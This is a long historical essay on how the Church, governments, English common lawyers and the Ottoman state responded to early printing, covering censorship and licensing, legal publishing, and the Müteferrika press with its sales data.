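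Rome also used printed pamphlets. Leo X's bull against Luther appeared in 1520 as a pamphlet with his coat of arms and an explanatory title, and printers in northern Europe reissued it at least eleven times. Meserve suggests that the papacy lost because of its message, since its pamphlets mostly restated the pope's supremacy while Luther addressed grievances that many Christians shared. Counting editions cannot settle this, because printers reissued some texts to meet demand and others because an official paid for them. Testing whether cities with presses were more likely to become Protestant requires statistical studies.

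### From customer to censor

The Church's first measures against printed books came long before Luther. In 1479 Sixtus IV authorised the University of Cologne to punish the printers, buyers and readers of heretical works. Hippe (2015), in *Why did the knowledge transition occur in the West*, lists the steps that followed. In 1487 Innocent VIII threatened offenders with excommunication, fines and the burning of their books. Alexander VI called for similar censorship throughout Christendom in 1501. In 1515 Leo X forbade anyone to print a book without the Church's permission, a rule known as pre-publication licensing. The papacy founded the Roman Inquisition, a court for heresy cases, in 1542, and a year later it banned the publication or sale of any book without the Inquisition's consent. The Index of prohibited books followed in 1559.

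Leo's licensing rule preceded the Ninety-Five Theses by two years, so the Church had seen some danger in the press before Luther made use of it. But it had done little to enforce its rules, and Hippe describes enforcement as lax even in Italy. Licensing required a competent reader wherever there was a press, and a local ruler willing to punish offenders. The French crown was more interested in the economic benefits of printing, and an English Act of 1484 aimed to attract foreign printers. The Inquisition and the Index came only after Luther. The threat to the Church's authority helps to explain why it made the rules, which had so little effect at first partly because they were hard to enforce.

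The Church kept buying printed works throughout. The Indexes were themselves printed books. After the Council of Trent (1545–1563), which reformed Catholic doctrine and worship, the Church needed new service books, and printers sought monopolies on them.

### Governments as customers

Governments generally started using print later than indulgence sellers. In the Low Countries, roughly today's Belgium and the Netherlands, the central government first used print for a new constitution for the county of Zeeland. According to Renaud Adam's chapter in *Print and Power*, the constitution was proclaimed in 1495–96 and printed in Antwerp shortly afterwards. Officials did not yet trust the printed text by itself. On three of the five surviving copies, a government secretary signed a statement that he had checked the copy against the original. One of the two secretaries missed printing errors that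 the other corrected.

In 1512, England's Parliament granted Henry VIII a tax for his war against France, and the government publicised it in printed booklets and posters. His minister Cardinal Wolsey also ordered blank forms for collecting the money. Stallybrass argues that indulgences, which had similar spaces to fill in by hand, were the model for these forms.

Local governments followed at very different times. Lyon was one of Europe's great trading cities, yet its council was reluctant to spread information in print until religious conflict and plague made the need urgent in the second half of the sixteenth century. The city had plenty of printers, so the delay probably reflected a lack of need rather than a lack of skills. Officials in the Austrian countryside did not take up printing until the eighteenth century.

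### Licensing and the printers who helped enforce it

Press controls grew partly out of requests from printers. In 1511 Claes de Grave of Antwerp went to court because an astrologer had sold the same predictions to him and a rival, Henrick Eckert. The judges gave de Grave one month's exclusive rights. Eckert then hired up to 16 apprentices to print the predictions as soon as the month ended. De Grave appealed to the Council of Brabant, the duchy's highest court, which in January 1512 barred other printers from copying any of his new books for six years. Adam identifies this as the first privilege, or exclusive right to print, that a civil government in the Low Countries granted to a printer.

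A privilege protected a printer's investment, and the government could withhold it. After the first edicts against Lutheran books in 1520 and 1521, the Council granted privileges only for particular editions. From 1529 every printer had to submit every text to Church and state examiners. In 1531 the government gave the printer Michiel Hillen a six-month monopoly on printing its ordinances, just as it issued a new edict against Lutherans.

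Such rights became very valuable. Michiel van Hamont, who held the monopoly on royal ordinances in Brussels from about 1560, printed almost 200 edicts and fewer than 15 other titles. Later holders kept the work in the family for generations. In 1570 Philip II appointed Christopher Plantin of Antwerp as chief printer and made him responsible for examining the skills and religious orthodoxy of everyone in the trade. Plantin tried to avoid this unpaid task by saying his Dutch was poor, but the king insisted.

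The government sometimes depended on people it had reason to distrust. The Brussels bookseller Marck Martens was accused in 1536 of selling heretical books, and four years later he obtained a privilege to print the ordinances against heresy. Willem Silvius, the first printer in the Low Countries with the title of King's Printer, spent nearly two months in prison in 1568 on suspicion of Protestant sympathies before the authorities acquitted him.

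England made a similar bargain on a larger scale. A royal charter of 1557 gave the Stationers' Company, the guild of the London book trade, a near-monopoly of printing and the power to search for illegal books. Its members had a motive to use that power, since an unlicensed printer was a competitor. A decree of 1586 made senior clergy responsible for licensing most books. The system collapsed in the early 1640s as the country moved towards civil war, but Parliament introduced its own licensing in 1643. After the monarchy returned, the Licensing Act of 1662 restored much of the old arrangement. The Act lapsed between 1679 and 1685, and for good in 1695, when the House of Commons declined to renew it.

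The Commons objected mainly to the Company's monopoly, the intrusive searches and the Act's impractical rules, and said little about any right to free expression. The government could still prosecute writers and printers after publication. Its authority was as much at stake in 1695 as before, but the people who had to vote for this form of control were no longer willing to accept its drawbacks.

### How far censorship worked

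By then, English publishers had long been getting round the law. Catherine of Braganza, the Catholic wife of Charles II, could legally order Catholic books for her chapel. In the 1670s the Portuguese ambassador, who was also her lord chamberlain, issued a warrant for her bookseller to produce 900 copies of an English mass book, far more than a chapel could use. His secretary claimed that someone had altered the figure from 100. Chelsea Reutcke's chapter in *Print and Power* shows that Catholic booksellers clustered around the queen's residence, Somerset House, and that at least one hid stock there. When Parliament and the king tried to exclude Catholics from the book trade around 1680, the best-known of them stayed in business.

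On the Continent, censorship was more successful in the first half of the sixteenth century. France, England and the Low Countries all banned Luther's works. Printers there disguised his texts as ordinary Catholic devotional books, left their names off the title page and used commonplace type. Some of the disguises were so good that scholars have only fairly recently recognised the texts as Luther's. Even so, Pettegree finds that by the time Luther died, most followers of the German reformers in these countries had fled or returned to conformity.

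The next wave of Protestants was harder to suppress. From the 1550s, salesmen carried baskets of books over the mountains from Geneva into France, and the German port of Emden supplied the Dutch. Around 1561, printers at Caen in Normandy left their names off Calvinist books but used type that any buyer could recognise. Pettegree argues that this also suited the city's magistrates, who could claim not to know who had printed the books if Catholic control returned. Local officials were no longer sure that enforcing the law was in their interest, though the law itself had not changed much.

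Bans could also draw attention to a book. Hippe cites historians who believe that putting a book on a list of forbidden works increased demand for it. In 1688 the Dutch leader William of Orange suppressed a pamphlet he had secretly sponsored against the English king. According to Rindert Jagersma, he did so both to hide his part in it and to attract readers.

Hippe also compares Luther with Jan Hus, a Bohemian priest whose writings the Church burned in the early fifteenth century, and argues that print made it impossible to destroy Luther's writings. But Hus's followers held much of Bohemia for generations, at first without printing presses. Political protection kept his movement alive, and it also mattered to Luther, whom the ruler of Saxony supported.

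Historians can count the banned books that circulated, but not the books that authors decided not to write or printers refused to accept. The surviving evidence therefore tends to make censorship look weaker than it was. Even allowing for that, the cases all suggest that censorship worked best where local rulers and magistrates wanted it to, and that papal decrees could not make up for a lack of local support.

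### Eisenstein, Johns and the power of the press

Historians disagree about how much of the change that accompanied printing came from the press itself. In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that print made texts more uniform, more permanent and far more widely available than hand copying could, and that these properties transformed religion, scholarship and science. Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books were no more fixed or reliable than manuscripts. He argued that readers could trust print only after printers, guilds, authors and officials had worked to make it trustworthy.

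The dispute affects what readiness meant for an institution. If Eisenstein was right, a church or government mainly had to prepare for consequences that the press would bring wherever it went, but if Johns was right, it also had to build the checks that made print useful. The Zeeland constitution supports Johns on this point, because the printed copies carried authority only once a secretary had compared and signed them. The experience of Luther's publishers supports him too. "Wittenberg" on a title page helped to sell a book, and printers elsewhere copied the town's distinctive designs, so buyers could not assume that a book that looked like a Wittenberg edition had been printed there.

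Such cases are weaker evidence against Eisenstein's larger claim. Unreliable copies can still spread an idea, and Luther's pamphlets reached several cities within days whether or not each reprint was accurate. Stallybrass agrees that printing was revolutionary but thinks both sides focus too much on books. In Britain's first census of production, in 1907, books made up only 14 per cent of the value of printed goods. Stallybrass argues that the most radical effect of the press was to make people write more by hand, because they had to fill in names and dates on blank forms.

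Lamal and colleagues criticise Eisenstein on different grounds, arguing that historians have paid too much attention to rebels and that established authorities shaped the history of print more than print undermined them. The steady business of printing ordinances, forms and service books supports this view for most years and places. It is less convincing for Germany in the 1520s, when the same commercial trade printed attacks on the Church, its best customer, and the Church could not stop it.

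### What survives and what has disappeared

Most of this evidence depends on copies that someone chose to keep. Libraries preserved large, handsome books, while people used up small devotional works and threw away forms and notices. Bruni and Pettegree (2016), in *Lost books*, point to the improbably large number of early books that survive in only one copy, which implies that many others have vanished. In a 1643 newspaper advertisement, an Amsterdam publisher offered new editions of eight popular religious works by the same preacher. Pettegree could not match any of these editions to a surviving copy.

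Losses among single sheets are worse. Bridwell Library's *Papal Indulgence 1480* describes an edition that survives in two copies, printed by Peter Schoeffer, a former associate of Gutenberg. Only three of Wolsey's tax forms survive. Pettegree and der Weduwen (2020), in *Forms, Handbills and Affixed Posters*, estimate that the seventeenth-century Dutch Republic produced at least 357,500 editions, excluding forms, handbills and posters.

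The finding that half of all books before 1520 were religious rests on catalogued editions, so it leaves out single-sheet jobs that nobody kept, including many that governments and clergy ordered. Counting editions also hides the size of each job. A catalogue would list the 20,000 certificates from Augsburg as one edition, and 300 copies of a 50-sheet book as one edition too. The certificates, printed four to a sheet, used 5,000 sheets of paper, while the book would use 15,000. But the certificates could reach far more people and brought the printer his money sooner.

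Dates of first use are also uncertain. Surviving evidence places the first English tax forms between 1512 and 1515, but earlier ones may have disappeared. A government with well-kept archives can therefore appear to have adopted printing before a neighbour that threw its old forms away.

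## Archival evidence: English common lawyers and the printed book

English lawyers could use printed law books by the 1480s, within a few years after William Caxton opened the country's first press. They took about another century to start trusting print over manuscript in court, and in 1640 they still disagreed about who else should read printed law. Royal judges had built up the common law these lawyers practised case by case, and nobody had set it down in a single code.

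### How lawyers learned before print

A young man who wanted to argue cases in the royal courts joined one of the four Inns of Court, societies in London where lawyers lived, taught and practised. He watched trials, listened to readings (lectures on statutes by senior members) and argued imaginary cases called moots. In the fifteenth century the readings covered a standard set of statutes, so most members acquired the same core of knowledge. They called it common learning, and no book contained all of it.

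Lawyers also kept manuscripts, mostly in law French, a dialect they kept using long after other English people had stopped speaking French. The most important were the year books, notes of arguments in court that went back to the late thirteenth century. In *The Commoning of the Common Law*, Ross (1998) describes how members of the Inns copied these texts from one another, leaving out what they did not need and adding queries and newer cases. Access depended on friends, relatives and seniority. One mid-sixteenth-century treatise on statutes shows no influence from Edmund Plowden's important case reports until Plowden published them in 1571, probably because its author had been too junior to borrow them.

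### The first law books and Tottel's patent

The first printed book of English law was Thomas Littleton's *Tenures* (1481), a treatise on landholding. Littleton introduced many of his rules with "it is said that", and advised readers to check doubtful points with his "wise masters learned in the law". Printers issued the first year books in the same decade, and historians of the printed statutes start their accounts in 1484. Abridgements, which summarised cases under headings, followed, with Nicholas Statham's in 1490 and Anthony Fitzherbert's much more successful one in 1516. Most of these books reminded trained lawyers of things they had already heard, and they would have baffled anyone else.

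In 1553 the Crown granted Richard Tottel a patent, the sole right to print books of common law, while the royal printer kept the statutes and proclamations. Unlike some earlier law printers, Tottel was not a lawyer. *He Creditted More the Printed Booke* (Williams 2010) cites evidence that law printers reprinted existing editions instead of comparing manuscripts, so a version that was rare in manuscript could become the standard text. Tottel's year book for the reign of Henry VII kept the same page numbers in its 1555, 1559 and 1563 printings. That helped lawyers cite it but also meant that errors survived from one printing to the next. In 1577 other printers complained that his prices hurt poor students.

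In the 1620s a 400-leaf manuscript volume of law reports cost about £13, at least ten times as much as a printed one, even though printed volumes sold at monopoly prices. Lawyers still kept writing and copying manuscripts. Ross reports that in the late sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries they produced between six and twelve manuscript volumes of reports for every printed one, and that by the 1630s only about half of the written common law was in print.

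### The debate over publishing the law

In prefaces written between about 1511 and 1525, John Rastell, a lawyer, printer and brother-in-law of Thomas More, argued that the law should be published. He reasoned that people cannot obey rules they do not know, so a law known only to a few is "a trap and a net". He also thought that a single law, known everywhere, would restrain local lords who each wanted their own rules. This argument suited the Tudor monarchs, who were extending royal justice into the counties.

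Ross finds little sign that lawyers opposed law printing before about 1575, almost a century after the first printed law book. The opponents accepted printed statutes and handbooks for local officials but disliked books that explained the reasoning behind the law. William Hudson put the objection most fully in a treatise of about 1621 on the Star Chamber, the royal court in which he practised. He argued that most people would use legal reasoning to disguise their misdeeds, and that dishonest men could ruin few victims if they did not know how to make their acts look lawful. He wanted the public to know what the law commanded, but he wanted to keep its reasons for lawyers. His treatise circulated widely in manuscript, and nobody printed it until the eighteenth century.

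Ferdinando Pulton, who had spent fifty years compiling statutes, had already answered objections of this kind in 1609. He wrote that physicians describe diseases to help readers avoid them, not to tempt them to catch them. Ross points out that the comparison is weaker than it looks, because many people want to evade taxes while nobody wants a disease.

Other supporters of publication argued that it would protect lawyers. William Sheppard, who published a treatise on property in 1648, expected a difficult law book to show laymen how little they understood and send them back to their lawyers. In the legitimacy model, lawyers disagreed about the sign of γ as well as its size, since some expected print to strengthen legal authority and others expected it to do the opposite. William Barlee, a struggling country lawyer, held both views. In 1578 he promised that his book on manorial law would reconcile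 lords with their tenants, then warned readers of the manuscript to hide it from "rash headed fellows" who might use it to harass the lords.

The opponents are hard to count because they left only a few direct statements, and historians know of most of them through replies by people like Pulton. Ross considers the possibility that there was little opposition beyond the surviving complaints, but concludes that the dispute was important. Pulton would hardly have answered a trivial complaint at such length, and Hudson presented his treatise to the new head of the royal chancery, who was unlikely to welcome the views of a crank.

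The objections grew after printed law books had become familiar, because more of the profession's authority was now at stake. The technology itself had changed little. In 1530 a lawyer could assume that only other lawyers would understand a law book. By 1600 more of the books were in English, there were more schools, and many gentlemen had spent a year or two at the Inns without becoming lawyers.

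### Litigation, misuse and political unity

Ross declines to judge which side's predictions were right, but the article's figures allow a partial test of the claim that printed law would lead to more lawsuits. The table compares the number of cases at an advanced stage in the two main common-law courts with the number of editions of law books suitable for general readers.

| Period | Cases at the start | Cases at the end | Editions for general readers |
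|---|---|---|---|
| 1490 to early 1560s | 2,100 | 5,278 | 5 (1501–1560) |
| Early 1560s to 1606 | 5,278 | 23,147 | 39 (1561–1600) |
| 1606 to 1640 | 23,147 | 28,734 | 78 (1601–1640) |

The count of editions leaves out statutes, handbooks for local officials and four older works that printers reissued constantly. With those four works included, the totals are 70, 77 and 102.

On either count, the timing fits the prediction poorly. Litigation more than quadrupled in the second period and rose by only about a quarter in the third, when printers issued the most books. Other causes explain much of the growth. The population roughly doubled between 1520 and 1640, trade expanded and local courts were weak. The royal courts heard only claims worth at least 40 shillings, and inflation raised many smaller disputes above that minimum. More lawsuits also created more demand for law books, so even a close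 match would not have shown that the books caused the lawsuits. Printing may still have encouraged some suits, and one old lawyer whom Barlee knew blamed the English translation of the statutes, which the count omits. John Hales, a supporter of written law, had expected clear laws to produce fewer suits, and his prediction did worse.

Hudson's side was partly right about misuse. In the 1580s a Puritan pamphleteer writing as Martin Marprelate found an argument for abolishing bishops in a statute about the queen's title. In 1604 Puritan leaders circulated advice to ministers on using statutes and the common-law courts to avoid dismissal. In 1609 the Jesuit Robert Persons spent 42 pages using the year books and the published case reports of Edward Coke, a leading judge, to argue against Coke himself. The authorities called this misuse, though the people doing it thought they were defending their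 rights. Hudson's more general fear, that ordinary cheats would learn to hide behind the law, remains untested because nobody has compared frauds before and after the books appeared.

Few laymen owned such books. In three Kentish towns between 1560 and 1640, law books appear in only 1 to 3 per cent of the lists of goods left by people outside the professions. But law books had become easier to find. None of the 85 titles that historians have identified in a York bookseller's stock in 1538 concerned the common law, whereas another York shop in 1616 had Littleton, Fitzherbert and several volumes of Coke.

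Rastell's hope for unity was partly fulfilled, because royal law spread at the expense of local and church courts. Henry VIII's government also had important statutes printed separately to win support for its break with Rome. By the early seventeenth century, however, the king's supporters and critics were arguing from the same texts. In a parliamentary debate of 1610 about import duties, royalists relied on how a printed statute was divided into chapters. James Whitelocke replied that the original manuscript had no divisions, so a limit on the king's power applied more widely than they claimed. Civil war broke out in 1642, but religion and taxation also divided the country, and no evidence separates their effects from that of law books.

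### When lawyers trusted print

Lawyers could object to laymen such as blacksmiths reading law books and still rely on those books themselves. Williams finds that during the sixteenth century lawyers increasingly based their arguments on written texts, particularly earlier decisions. At the same time common learning declined, as readers at the Inns chose their own subjects and students spent more time on books. By about 1600 some judges gave printed reports more credit than manuscripts. Chief Justice Anderson refused to follow a manuscript report in 1602. In 1630 Justice Croke argued that a gate across a highway was not a nuisance, because "no book in law" called an open gate one, and he almost certainly meant a printed book. David Ibbetson's study of leading cases, which Ross cites, likewise found that lawyers in the late sixteenth century relied overwhelmingly on printed sources in court,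 although they owned many more reports in manuscript.

Fairness was one reason to prefer print. The poet John Donne, who had studied law, preached in 1628 that it was unjust to argue from manuscripts that not everyone could see. Accuracy was a weaker reason. Jane Yetsweirt, a later holder of Tottel's patent, claimed to have improved a year book, but her text was identical to an earlier printing. Another printer, Robert Redman, added cross-references to the year books, and Coke mistook them for evidence of how fourteenth-century lawyers had cited cases.

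Readers seem to have trusted a report largely because they knew who had written it, and from 1586 they also knew that senior judges had to approve new law books. This supports Adrian Johns's view that people had to make print trustworthy. Readers could also trust a manuscript because they knew who had written it. In 1578, for example, Thomas Egerton, later Lord Chancellor Ellesmere, cited the unprinted reports of William Bendlowes, a well-known lawyer.

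Once judges preferred print, lawyers could use it to exclude new arguments. In the early seventeenth century, the common-law courts issued writs of prohibition, which stopped church courts and other rivals from hearing particular cases. Coke defended the practice with precedents from unprinted court records. His opponents cited printed books in reply, and James I agreed that the books should prevail. Williams concludes that some lawyers used print to protect old ideas, whereas Elizabeth Eisenstein had argued that even reprinting old works could lead to new ideas.

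The preference for print could hold back whole areas of law. The law of slander was developing in this period, but slander cases take up only about two and a half pages of James Dyer's printed reports, a volume of 377 leaves. A lawyer who wanted recent decisions on slander needed manuscripts.

The government did not consistently insist on print. William Noy, a Crown lawyer, later used old manuscript records to justify royal policies, and the judge Richard Hutton complained that Noy only pretended to base his novelties on them. Williams suggests that the Crown did not need to push the preference for print further, because it could win under the existing rules of argument.

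Print also gave one author's version of a case unusual weight. Ellesmere complained that Coke had published a decision while the losing side was still appealing, and that the loser had then become discouraged. Other lawyers would have added the result of the appeal in the margin of a manuscript. Lawyers in London could still do this in their printed copies, but a country magistrate had only Coke's text.

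### Why more law appeared in English

Lawyers could easily control access to print as long as they published in law French. Coke said in 1602 that he used it to keep untrained readers from picking up errors and harming themselves. Books in English existed, but before the later 1620s they covered only a selection of the law. Printers then began to issue works that had circulated only in manuscript. Henry Finch's survey of the common law appeared in English in 1627, Francis Bacon's collection of legal maxims in 1630, the first English report of a case in 1636 and Chief Justice Hobart's reports in 1641. Coke also published a long commentary on Littleton in English in 1628, and assured readers that it would do no harm.

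Ross connects the growth of publishing in English with a change in political ideas. James I and his supporters treated the law as coming from the king, while their critics called it every subject's inheritance, which implied that subjects had a right to read it.

In *Law, Language and the Printing Press in the Reign of Charles I*, Williams (2019) gives a more mundane explanation. Lawyers had begun to write their notes in English. One report of a 1608 case opens in law French, changes to English for the facts and returns to French for the argument. The profession was also losing control of its manuscripts, and once a copy in English reached a bookseller, he could print it without a translator. Some printers did so in breach of the common-law patent. Williams criticises Ross for not considering how changes in manuscripts affected printing.

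This second explanation fits the timing better, because supporters of publication had been making their case for a century without getting these works into print. It is also consistent with the idea that the difficulty of control mattered, since the works were printed when the barrier became easier to evade, even though some lawyers still objected. It does not explain everything, because opinions and fear of the government still had some influence. Coke deliberately chose English for his commentary, and works on political and constitutional questions mostly stayed out of print in English until the 1640s.

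Parliament went further in 1650 and required English in law books and court proceedings. Opponents warned that a law that people only half understood would produce more lawsuits. After the monarchy returned in 1660, lawyers went back to law French and Latin.

### Whether print changed the profession

David Harvey, a New Zealand judge, tested Eisenstein's theory on English lawyers in *The Law Emprynted and Englysshed* (2015). According to Pepels's (2017) review, *The Invention of the Printing Press*, Harvey concluded that print changed how lawyers thought, but not fundamentally, because they kept using manuscripts. Pepels praises the book's account of legal training but finds its treatment of the public weaker. Rising sales do not prove that laymen understood the law better, and Harvey did not examine literacy or the book trade outside London. The York and Kent records partly fill that gap,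 and they suggest that law books became much easier to buy but remained rare in ordinary homes.

The survival of manuscripts is a poor test of how much print changed legal practice, because lawyers could keep copying them and still treat printed cases differently in court, as Anderson and Croke did. For most of the sixteenth century, lawyers fitted printed books into their existing habits, using them as reminders and writing new cases in the margins. The larger change came around 1600, when a case's appearance in print began to affect whether a judge would accept it. By then law books had been printed for more than a century, and the decline of common learning had left lawyers with less shared knowledge to rely on.

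English lawyers used print early, came to rely on it late, and kept much of the law in a language that outsiders could not read. Expected gain explains the early use, since printed books were cheap and lawyers already needed the texts. Skills and organisation help to explain the delay in relying on print, because lawyers who had learned the law together by ear had less need of a printed authority. Authority at stake explains the resistance to outside readers, though some lawyers, including Rastell, Pulton and Sheppard, wanted the public to read the law.

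Lawyers on the Continent studied Roman and church law at universities, from Latin texts, and had no equivalent of the Inns' common learning. Law printing grew there too, and the number of law books in the Frankfurt fair's catalogues doubled between 1570–1590 and 1600–1620. Some Continental lawyers worried about having too many sources, and a few proposed banning imported law books. England also had a single patent for common-law books and a profession concentrated in one city, which both made control easier. The English case is good evidence that use, reliance and outside access can change at different times, but the dates and reasons may not apply to other countries.

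We also cannot infer how courts responded to printing from how lawyers did. Judges and barristers trained at the same Inns and used the same printed books, but court clerks went on writing the official record of each case by hand, in abbreviated Latin.

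## Archival evidence: the Ottoman Empire and Korea

In Latin Europe, rulers and clergy argued over which books printers could issue and who should read them. In the Ottoman Empire, hardly anyone printed in Arabic script, the script of government and Islam, for nearly three centuries after Gutenberg. Historians disagree about whether the sultans forbade it. Korea's government cast metal type long before Gutenberg, but it printed mainly for officials and scholars.

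### Ottoman presses before 1727

David and Samuel ben Nahmias, brothers who arrived after Spain expelled its Jews, opened the empire's first press in Istanbul in 1493. *The Müteferrika Press* (Sabev, 2025) lists later Hebrew presses in Salonica, Damascus, Cairo and several other cities. Abgar of Tokat, an Armenian who had learned printing in Venice, opened a press in Istanbul in 1567 and issued six books in about two years.

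Sabev found no document showing that these printers needed the sultan's permission. Officials interfered when one religious community complained about another. In January 1628 janissaries destroyed a Greek press in Istanbul. Jesuit missionaries, worried by a book that attacked them, had persuaded the court that the press was hostile to Islam. In 1701 the government closed an Armenian press for printing Catholic texts but left the other Armenian presses alone, on the grounds that Armenians had always printed books.

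Christians in Aleppo printed religious books in Arabic script from 1706 to 1711, but no Muslim ran a press until the 1720s. But Muslims had printed texts long before Gutenberg. *A New Narrative of Premodern Afro-Eurasian Printing* (Richardson, 2022) describes printing in the lands of the Abbasid caliphs from about 900 to 1430, beginning with Islamic religious texts in Arabic. At least one block print from Egypt carries verses of the Qur'an. This makes it hard to argue that Islam had always forbidden printing sacred words, although readers who accepted a short printed text might still have objected to a complete printed Qur'an.

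### The supposed bans of 1485 and 1515

Many modern histories state that Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485 on pain of death, and that his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. No text of either decree survives. In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, Schwartz (2017) traced the story to early modern European writers. According to the historian Ann Blair's (2023) summary of this work, the earliest source Schwartz found was a French book of 1584 by André Thevet, who had travelled in the Near East but knew no Arabic and gave no evidence for his claim.

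The story changed as later writers repeated it. *Printing banned by Islam?* (Pearse, 2009) reproduces a translation of Thevet's passage, in which the first decree dates from 1483 and forbids the Turks to use printed books. Modern historians quote a version in which the decree dates from 1485 and makes printing a crime.

Schwartz could confirm only two sultans' decrees about printing, and neither was a ban. In 1588 Murad III protected two European merchants who were importing printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish. People had been forcing open their shipments, and Murad complained that they were taking the goods for little or no payment. He ordered them to pay the correct price. His complaint suggests that they wanted the goods for less than they were worth, though Sabev believes that local Muslims opened the shipments because the books angered them. The second decree is the 1727 permission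 to print.

The lack of a text is weak evidence against the bans. Coşgel and colleagues mention a Turkish historian's finding, published in 1916, that the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553, so a genuine decree of 1485 would probably be missing too. The better reason to doubt the bans is that the claim first appears a century after the event, in the work of an unreliable author.

The evidence is better for a narrower rule against printing in Arabic type. The French naturalist Pierre Belon, who was in Istanbul between 1546 and 1549, wrote that the city's Jewish printers could not use Arabic type. Another French traveller, Nicolas de Nicolay, wrote the same about Jewish refugees from Spain and Portugal. The two may have heard it from the same people, but a letter of 1634 is separate evidence. Its writer, the Jewish book collector Jacob Roman, hoped to revive Jewish printing in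 Istanbul with a book in Hebrew, Arabic and Latin. He wrote that nobody there printed in Arabic type because "the Turks do not want it", so he planned to set the Arabic in Hebrew letters.

Roman had a practical reason to know the rules, so his letter deserves more weight than the travellers' reports. John-Paul Ghobrial, another historian of Ottoman printing, has suggested that restrictions on non-Muslim printers gave rise to the story of a general ban. This seems the most likely explanation, and none of these witnesses describes a sultan stopping a Muslim from printing.

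### What the permission of 1727 implies

Coşgel and colleagues acknowledge the doubts about the edict of 1485 but still infer that the sultans severely restricted printing in Arabic script. In the 1727 decree, Ahmed III promised that printing would be "unveiled like a bride" and would "not again be hidden", which they read as the end of a major restriction. They also point out that, before the eighteenth century, all the printed books in Arabic script in the empire came from abroad.

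The image of the bride is weak evidence for this argument, because the whole decree is ornate and something hidden may be either forbidden or simply unfamiliar. Ahmed did not mention an earlier ban. He blamed the shortage of books on the Mongol invasions, the loss of Muslim Spain and careless copying. Pearse notes that a decree lapsed when the sultan who had issued it died or lost his throne, so Ahmed may have had no ban to repeal. But if printing had recently been a capital crime, somebody would probably have mentioned it. Ahmed instead asked the chief mufti, the empire's senior religious jurist, whether Islamic law allowed printing. The mufti approved, provided that educated men checked the proofs.

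İbrahim Müteferrika's application for permission to print does not prove that printing was illegal without it, since European printers sought similar privileges in places where printing was legal. Müteferrika, the printer who received the decree, had also asked the state for money. Schwartz argues, in Blair's summary, that Müteferrika printed the decree in his first book to promote his press.

The absence of earlier printed books does not settle the question either, since weak demand or costly type could also explain it. There was also more early printing than historians once believed. Müteferrika printed a map of the Sea of Marmara from a woodblock in 1719–20, and in his application he told the grand vizier, who supported him, that he had been trying to print for eight years. Sabev's article *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) describes block-printed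 poll-tax receipts in Arabic script from the 1690s. If the government ordered them, it was already using print for its own business, but forgers may have made them, in which case they would be weak evidence of official policy.

Pearse still concludes that printing was banned in practice, because foreigners repeatedly saw a chance to make money from it but none managed to start a press. Those refusals are good evidence that the authorities stopped foreigners and religious minorities from printing in Arabic script. They don't show how a sultan before 1727 would have answered a well-connected Muslim, because there is no record of one asking for permission to print.

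### Müteferrika's press and its readers

Müteferrika came from Kolozsvár in Transylvania, now Cluj in Romania, where a well-known printer had revived the local press in 1689. He converted to Islam and became an Ottoman diplomat. His partner, Said Efendi, who had visited Paris with an Ottoman embassy in 1720–21, helped pay for their press. A Jewish printer and type-cutter named Jona provided equipment and advice. Istanbul therefore had the skills to print in Arabic script once somebody with influence at court wanted to use them.

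The decree of July 1727 allowed the partners to print dictionaries and books on subjects such as history, medicine, astronomy and geography. It excluded religious law, theology, the traditions of the Prophet and commentaries on the Qur'an. Müteferrika had left these subjects out of his request, and historians debate whether he expected a refusal or had no interest in them.

The best evidence on his business is an inventory of his possessions from April 1747, a few months after his death. In *Formation of Ottoman Print Culture (1726-1746)*, Sabev compared the unsold stock with the number of copies printed. An asterisk in the table marks a total that includes at least one estimated print run.

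| Work | Date | Copies printed | Unsold in 1747 | Share gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic–Turkish dictionary | 1729 | 500 | 1 | over 99% |
| Five works of history and travel | 1729–1730 | 3,700 | 1,114 | 70% |
| Turkish grammar in French | 1730 | 1,000 | 84 | 92% |
| History of the caliphs | 1730 | 500 | 235 | 53% |
| World geography | 1732 | 500 | 249 | 50% |
| Works on government, magnetism and wars in Bosnia | 1732–1741 | 1,500* | 240 | 84% |
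| Historical calendar | 1733 | 500 | 226 | 55% |
| Na'ima's history | 1734 | 500 | 112 | 78% |
| Raşid's history | 1741 | 500* | 306 | 39% |
| Persian–Turkish dictionary | 1742 | 500* | 409 | 18% |

About 69 per cent of the 9,700 copies had been sold or given away. Sabev argues that earlier historians were wrong to call the press a fiasco, and points out that Europe's first printers issued runs of similar size and often went bankrupt. The comparison is fair, but these sales took eighteen years, during which Müteferrika cut some prices by half. The total also includes gifts to foreign courts and copies of a grammar intended mainly for French students.

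Sabev also examined the estates of Istanbul's tax-exempt official class. In inventories from 1724 to 1748, he found 335 people who had left more than three books, but only 16 of them owned Müteferrika's editions. Those 16 were mostly soldiers, bureaucrats and religious officials. Most of the 335 had collected mainly religious books, which Müteferrika could not print, so his sales are a poor guide to how well printed books would have sold if he had been free to print anything.

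After Müteferrika died, his press issued only a second edition of the Arabic–Turkish dictionary, in 1755–56, before the government revived it in 1784. Giambattista Toderini and Mouradgea d'Ohsson, two Europeans who wrote about the empire in the late eighteenth century, thought the press had stopped simply because it depended on one man. Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* similarly presents Müteferrika as an accident in a society that was not ready for him.

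### Religious scholars and calligraphers at the press

Religious scholars worked with the press from the start. The decree named three judges and the head of a dervish lodge to check the proofs. Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, shows how heavily later printing relied on religious scholars. Senior judges took charge of the press after Müteferrika's death. When the government founded an Imperial Press in 1797, mainly to produce textbooks, a professor from a religious college became its first director. In 1831 Sultan Mahmud II chose another scholar, Mehmed Esad, to run his official newspaper, and soon put him in charge of the Imperial Press as well.

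The scholars' training in manuscripts was useful there. A corrector prepared each text for the typesetter, often by comparing several handwritten versions and choosing between them. A collator then checked the result against the original, usually by reading it aloud. Esad compared four versions of one Arabic encyclopedia and complained that the task had damaged his health. He had no objection to printing, but he resented the French lawyer who edited the newspaper's French edition because he saw foreigners taking jobs and favours.

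Calligraphers drew the models from which craftsmen cut new Arabic type. They found more paid work after 1831, when lithography reached Istanbul. A scribe wrote out the text by hand on special paper, and the printer transferred it to a stone that could produce many copies. The resulting book looked like a manuscript.

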